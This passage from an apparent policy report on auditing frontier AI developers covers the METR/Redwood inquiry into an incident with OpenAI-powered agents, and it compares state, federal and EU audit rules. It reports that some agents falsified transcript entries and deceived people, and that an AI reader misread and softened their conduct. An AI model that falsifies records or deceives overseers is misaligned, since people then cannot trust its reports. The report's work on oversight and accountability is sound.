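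The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit because the additional data changed their findings. For example, they had thought one name in the messages referred to a phase of a project. They learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work, a fact that a two-day investigation would have missed.

Some of the records were themselves unreliable, because about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified.

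### An AI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had been a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading all the transcripts at 250 words a minute would have taken about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, the same OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation.

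The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described plain deception without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

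Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Their findings on what the agents were thinking or hiding are therefore weaker than the sequence of events, which they could compare with Hugging Face's account. Having a second model from a different developer read the transcripts would have been a useful check, because the investigators could have concentrated on passages where the two models disagreed. OpenAI would probably have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a publicly available model on its own computers.

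### What OpenAI could remove

The agreement allowed the investigators to describe its general scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published version. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers what kind of material was missing. At the top of the report, the investigators stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

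This is a sensible way to handle trade secrets in an audit, because readers learn whether a conclusion depends on something they can't see. It doesn't help with evidence that the company never showed the investigators.

In one of the marked cuts, OpenAI withheld details of how it trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. Those details might well help a competitor, but they might also help people understand why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI at least claimed secrecy for particular passages, while xAI lost its first attempt to block California's training data law partly because it would not be that specific.

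OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers have to trust that the paraphrases are fair, which matters when judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone.

OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone as well as on secrecy, and the investigators made some changes in response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows that refusing payment does not make an auditor fully independent, since METR still needs companies to let it in.

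### Precedent or restriction

The investigators wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, its staff answered questions openly, and it supplied more data when they found the first set inadequate. The terms were also better than some earlier ones. When METR reviewed the safety testing of an open OpenAI model in 2025, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval (METR, 2025).

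Critics object that OpenAI kept too much control over the investigation. In a letter to the company on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argues that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property, they can examine AI systems too.

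The critics' strongest objection is to the investigation's scope. OpenAI's later disclosures fixed much of the problem caused by the first selection of data, but more transcripts could not settle questions that the agreement had excluded, including whether there was a broader pattern. Blumenthal wrote in his letter that researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and he argued that the agents' activity was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

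The limits mattered more once OpenAI began using the report to answer other people's questions. The Office of Representative Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he requested and had pointed him to published material, including the METR and Redwood report. According to Fortune (2026), Representative Pat Ryan said that he and Casar had also asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer their questions.

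### The powers of an air accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, investigates air accidents in the United States. It decides what an investigation will cover, and it can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena documents and witnesses. An airline can't rule out questions about maintenance or pilot training, whereas OpenAI ruled out questions about safeguards and how it trained its model.

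The board still relies on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline to help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best, but they do not write its analysis. It normally protects trade secrets, though it can publish one if safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. Its conclusions cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to hide their mistakes. OpenAI's researchers could likewise have helped outside investigators without the company controlling what the investigators published.

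Air accident investigators also have better records. Airliners must carry flight recorders that log the time of each measurement. OpenAI's transcripts did not record the time of each action, and the company said it could not reconstruct those times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. In their tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours.

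The voluntary investigation was quick, however. Wijk and colleagues published their report 28 days after agreeing the terms. The safety board usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts in about a month, but often needs more than a year to establish the cause. The OpenAI report is detailed and useful as a preliminary account, but a crash investigation would go on to establish the cause.

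Goyal and colleagues describe the METR and Redwood inquiry as the only external investigation of the breach, which triggered no mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026) that the incident showed the need for better rules on sharing information. They have since called for a federal body with the staff and expertise to investigate serious AI incidents, the power to compel documents and testimony, and the ability to work with groups such as METR. Common Dreams quotes their argument that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. Hugging Face had, however, reported the attack to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general had shown interest.

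A body like this would remove one of the pressures the METR and Redwood investigators described, because a company could not refuse to invite it back after a harsh report. Staff might speak less freely to officials who could subpoena them, particularly if their answers could lead to a fine. Keeping the body's conclusions out of damages suits, as American law does for air accidents, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

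### Later agreements

Anthropic has since agreed to wider terms without being required to by law. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate incidents in which a misconfigured security test gave its model Claude access to the open internet. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR would be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. As written, these terms remove two of the main restrictions in the OpenAI case, the fixed dates and the shortage of time.

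Other work for Anthropic still followed older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole review, which METR published in October. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. The reviewers saw only the company's internal risk report, and they expected future work to have different terms.

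METR also set out its approach to transparency in October. Its later agreement with Anthropic let it tell readers whether the company had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's right to make cuts did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it in public. In one of two reports published on 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

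The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers had no way to judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

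## Audit requirements for frontier AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access and negotiated the terms of each review. Governments are starting to set such terms. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, and Congress is considering a stricter federal version. The European Commission can already test a model or appoint experts to do it. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Some of these auditors would only check whether a company kept its own commitments, while others would judge whether the commitments were good enough.

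### Which companies and what kind of audit

Most of the rules apply to developers based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The American threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, which would take 10,000 chips about 116 days at 10¹⁵ calculations a second each.

| | Who is covered | What the auditor examines | What the auditor may see | What the company may redact | Who gets the full report |
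|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the company follows the law's rules on safety frameworks | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The company and the auditor |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | The same thresholds for the main duties | No audit required | Not applicable | Much the same, in the company's own documents | No audit report |
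| White House accord | The six companies | Safety controls that the companies are still defining | Not in the published deadlines | Not in the published deadlines | Not in the published deadlines |
| Federal bill, yearly audit | Over 10²⁶ calculations, $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the company follows its own framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | As in Illinois, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The company, the auditor and a Commerce Department official |
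| Federal bill, licensed assessment | As above, but $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate | The same, unredacted | The same, plus private personal details | Also the Attorney General, on request |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | The model's risks and the company's compliance | The Commission can demand access, including source code | Sensitive commercial and security details, in public summaries | The Commission's AI Office |

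California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to DLA Piper (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and to send officials their assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of serious incidents. But only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

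*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. This checking is the weak point because officials without an auditor must rely largely on documents the company wrote. The report calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. One of its 13 authors now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

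### Illinois: checking a company against its own framework

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must explain in the framework how they recognise and respond to a dangerous model, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they handle risks from models they use internally.

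The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Illinois SB 315, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend two weeks before each release testing whether the model can help with biological weapons, and the auditor finds that it tested one model for nine days. The developer has broken its promise, but nine days would have been more than enough if it had promised two. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the audit as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended.

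The audit also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and published reports, not the separate section on reporting serious incidents. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service without having to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

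Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The law doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model, though an auditor could argue that these are necessary too. The company may make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Defence experts who examined the TrueAllele DNA software under similar restrictions had to press for a copy they could run. The auditor's report must at least describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor did more than read documents.

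Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for more, they are entitled only to a redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted version they hold from public records requests, although it gives them no right to obtain one. The company must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for at least five years, so a court might eventually see it. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, by contrast, regulators get the full audit report from the start.

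### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit, including a yearly check of whether large developers followed their own frameworks. This check is similar to the one in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The thresholds also differ, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would need the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

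Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models the company used only internally. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

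Several of these provisions would have helped the investigators at OpenAI. The verifier could question staff and examine systems, and the company's security restrictions would have to be "narrowly tailored". The report would have to describe any material limit on what the verifier could see. It would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes in tone before officials read it. Officials who thought a redaction in the public version was too broad could have the Under Secretary review it.

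The yearly audit lacks that review procedure, though the Under Secretary would get an unredacted copy. The bill also makes "risk-prevention mechanisms" a ground for redaction, which Illinois does not. That ground could cover nearly everything of interest in a safety audit.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this is the first time the company has backed such a federal requirement. OpenAI also stands to gain from the bill, which would bar states from setting their own transparency, auditing and incident reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this ban, so the Illinois audits might never begin.

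The other lead sponsor is Rep. Jay Obernolte, whose office argues in a statement that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that said an earlier draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

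### European evaluations

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to evaluate their own models, try to provoke dangerous behaviour in them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't require a yearly audit. Most developers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and Meta declined to sign.

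The code also requires outside evaluators, chosen by the company, to test each model for systemic risks. The company is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are so scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help create more. The company must send the AI Office its full safety report, with cuts only where national security law requires them. Any public summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards.

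Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either when the company's documents are not enough to show compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets and source code. These enforcement powers began in August 2026.

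### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding".

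In December the companies agreed on 31 December as the deadline for forming internal monitoring teams, hiring external auditors and announcing a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

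The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the audits. Because the standards are internal, each company may end up with a different one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. That could change if the government's AI task force lets the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes this option. Common standards would make the audits easier to compare, but the companies would still have a large say in how strict those standards were.

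### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. They want every audit to state its level.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends a limited time on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper proposing these levels describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, which the paper calls for the most advanced developers to reach soon, the auditor uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor relies on even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion.

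When a company says that its model weights are secure, an auditor first has to ask which attackers they are secure against. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for weights. The lowest would stop only amateurs, while the highest is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A company could honestly say that its weights were secure at the second level and still be nearly defenceless against a foreign intelligence service.

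Once the claim is precise, audits at the four levels might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reads the security policy, questions the security team and spends two weeks trying to break into one system | The company's list of where it keeps the weights, and most of its documents |
| AAL-2 | Also checks access logs against staff records, interviews engineers and tests offices and suppliers | That the company has not altered or withheld logs |
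| AAL-3 | Also builds a separate list of computers that could hold the weights, using purchase, power and network records | That nobody is running an elaborate deception |
| AAL-4 | Also monitors those computers continuously with equipment the company can't tamper with | Mainly the auditor's own equipment and staff |

Some evidence is stronger than its place in the table suggests. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limits the data leaving its servers to 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, and someone would be much more likely to notice. An auditor can test that limit by trying to exceed it, which is far more convincing than reading that it exists. But the test covers only the servers the auditor knows about, and at the first two levels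 the company supplies the list of servers.

The auditor also can't confirm security the way a financial auditor confirms a bank balance. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a lack of evidence may mean that no theft occurred or that nobody detected it. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could say much more about current protection than about what happened before the monitoring began.

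Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and call for research and pilot audits to make them feasible. Earlier cases show some of what is missing. Google's enclave relied on code that outsiders couldn't fully inspect, and the investigators at OpenAI could not detect evidence missing from both sets of records the company gave them. An auditor would also need experts in chips, networks, AI models and company governance. Few organisations have all of these, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

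Even a finding made with high assurance can quickly become outdated. It may no longer hold if, for example, the company moves its weights to a new data centre a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. They would audit slow-changing matters, such as governance, occasionally and in depth, monitor fast-changing ones automatically, and add reviews after major releases or incidents. The Illinois law's yearly audit does not follow this approach. The federal bill comes closer, with its six-monthly assessments and seven-day updates.

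### Theft, copying and dangerous findings

Developers have good reason to worry that someone could steal their model weights from an auditor. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights, and the thief can remove the safety training. If six developers each gave the same auditor a copy of their weights, a spy would need to break into only one organisation to get all six models.

Auditors seldom need a copy of a model's weights, because they can analyse them on the developer's own computers. The risk of theft is therefore a weak argument against allowing that analysis, although it is a strong argument against handing over the weights.

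Someone can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the model itself, by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. An auditor who holds 3,000 conversations of 500 tokens each collects 1.5 million tokens, which is very little for distillation and probably far less than a busy commercial customer collects. The risk per answer is higher if the auditor sees the model's full reasoning, which some developers hide from customers partly to prevent copying, but auditors looking for deception need that reasoning most. A developer can log the auditor's queries, cap their number and forbid training on the answers.

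Dangerous findings are harder to handle, because the auditor's own work creates them. A report might contain a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, or name a server that gives access to the model's weights. A developer can fix the server in a day, but may not be able to fix the model without retraining it. There is a sound case for keeping such details out of the public version, and the federal bill allows a confidential annex for them. The public version could still state how many serious failures the auditor found, how many the developer has fixed and how long the fixes took.

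Most of the proposed arrangements keep sensitive material in fewer hands:

- **On-site review.** Auditors read documents and run tests at the company, and take away only their conclusions. This prevents most accidental leaks, but makes it hard for anyone to recheck the work later.
- **Small cleared teams.** Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The rest of the team must then trust two or three colleagues. They also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the investigators at OpenAI found that an AI reader could make serious mistakes without their noticing.
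- **Full reports for regulators only.** Officials can check whether the company's redactions are reasonable. The drawback is that a single office would hold a list of every developer's weaknesses, so it would need excellent security itself.

Another option is to embed evaluators in the company, with a desk, a staff badge and permission to attend meetings. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with resident inspectors, who work full-time at nuclear plants. An embedded evaluator could notice the same day that engineers had skipped a test, instead of depending on a selection of transcripts months later. But evaluators who spend years beside the same colleagues may start to see things as the company does, which is why the commission moves its inspectors after at most seven years. None of the American laws requires embedding, but the federal bill's continuous assessment, with access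 to staff and systems, could develop into something like it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. This rules out an auditor who owns shares in the company, but not one who hopes to be hired again the next year. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI, would count.

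The scandal at the energy company Enron comes up often in this debate. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts and inflating profits, and many people concluded that Andersen had been reluctant to offend such a good client. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.

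Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking the bank directly, so in terms of assurance levels, it took on trust something it could have checked.

The Enron case supports separating auditing from consulting, but that would not have exposed the fraud at Wirecard. There, auditors needed evidence from someone other than the company they were auditing. Germany already had a public body overseeing auditors, so Wirecard is also a reason to be cautious about relying on supervision. Both frauds concerned money, for which auditors had detailed rules and bank records. An AI auditor has no comparable rules or records for checking a claim such as "this model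 will not deceive its developer".

Better evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much the payment rule alone achieved. Smoke is also simpler to recheck than AI safety. But a similar system would be easy to design for six companies. Each could pay into a fund that a regulator would use to hire the auditors.

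Brundage and colleagues want such payment models explored urgently. In the meantime, they propose disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also recommend accrediting auditors by grade and specialty, and creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

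The federal bill would adopt part of this. The Under Secretary would license verifiers and examine their funding. If models a verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, the Under Secretary would revoke its licence, unless the verifier had recommended the right fix and the company had ignored it. Developers would still choose among the licensed verifiers. Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity might persuade cautious firms to enter a risky market, but it removes one of the pressures that make financial auditors careful. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for good-faith auditors, provided it doesn't leave a gap in liability.

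Many of those commenting on audit rules would profit from them. Duggan (2026), in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, encourages company boards to take a more active role in AI oversight. Duggan is a risk consulting partner at EY, which audits Google under the EU's platform rules and could bid for work under the accord. The law firm Latham & Watkins, which calls the audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the other two states' laws, advises companies on such rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which evaluate AI systems or could be hired to do so. Their arguments may still be right, but these groups are likely to see more need for audits than a developer would.

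### Cost, false comfort and missing standards

Supporters of compulsory access argue that the alternatives are inadequate. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure can't settle whether a frontier model is safe, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also consider a company's own assurances insufficient. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Compulsory access would also mean that auditors don't have to worry about being invited back.

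Opponents worry about cost, leaks and false comfort. The cost matters mainly to smaller developers. A $5 million audit would take 1% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million, but only 0.01% at one with $50 billion. The thresholds in Illinois and the federal bill address much of the cost objection, though they would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Each additional auditor adds some risk of leaks, which is a reason for the precautions described above.

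The more serious objection is that audits can give false comfort. A company can show a clean audit report to customers, legislators and courts, few of whom will read the section on what the auditor couldn't see. Brundage and colleagues also fear that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The platform audits in Europe suggest that this fear is justified, since many of them checked procedures more than harm. Publishing the assurance level on the first page would help. An AAL-1 finding that weights are secure should be worded as a finding about the systems and documents the auditor saw.

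Others doubt that there are firm standards to audit against. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI safety. The federal bill repeats much of this passage but replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", possibly because its drafters saw the problem.

The bill's standard for very large developers is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and thinks the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of that disaster is below 2%. At 1% the expected loss is $100 billion, and at 4% $400 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance, so two competent verifiers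 could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the model should be on the market.

This is a good reason to begin with narrower claims, such as who can read the weights or whether the company ran the tests it promised. Auditors can check those now, and the results would show which measures predict trouble. Complete standards could take a long time to develop, because standards in other industries grew partly out of audits and the failures those audits missed. Under the Illinois timetable, developers don't have to hire their first auditors until January 2028.
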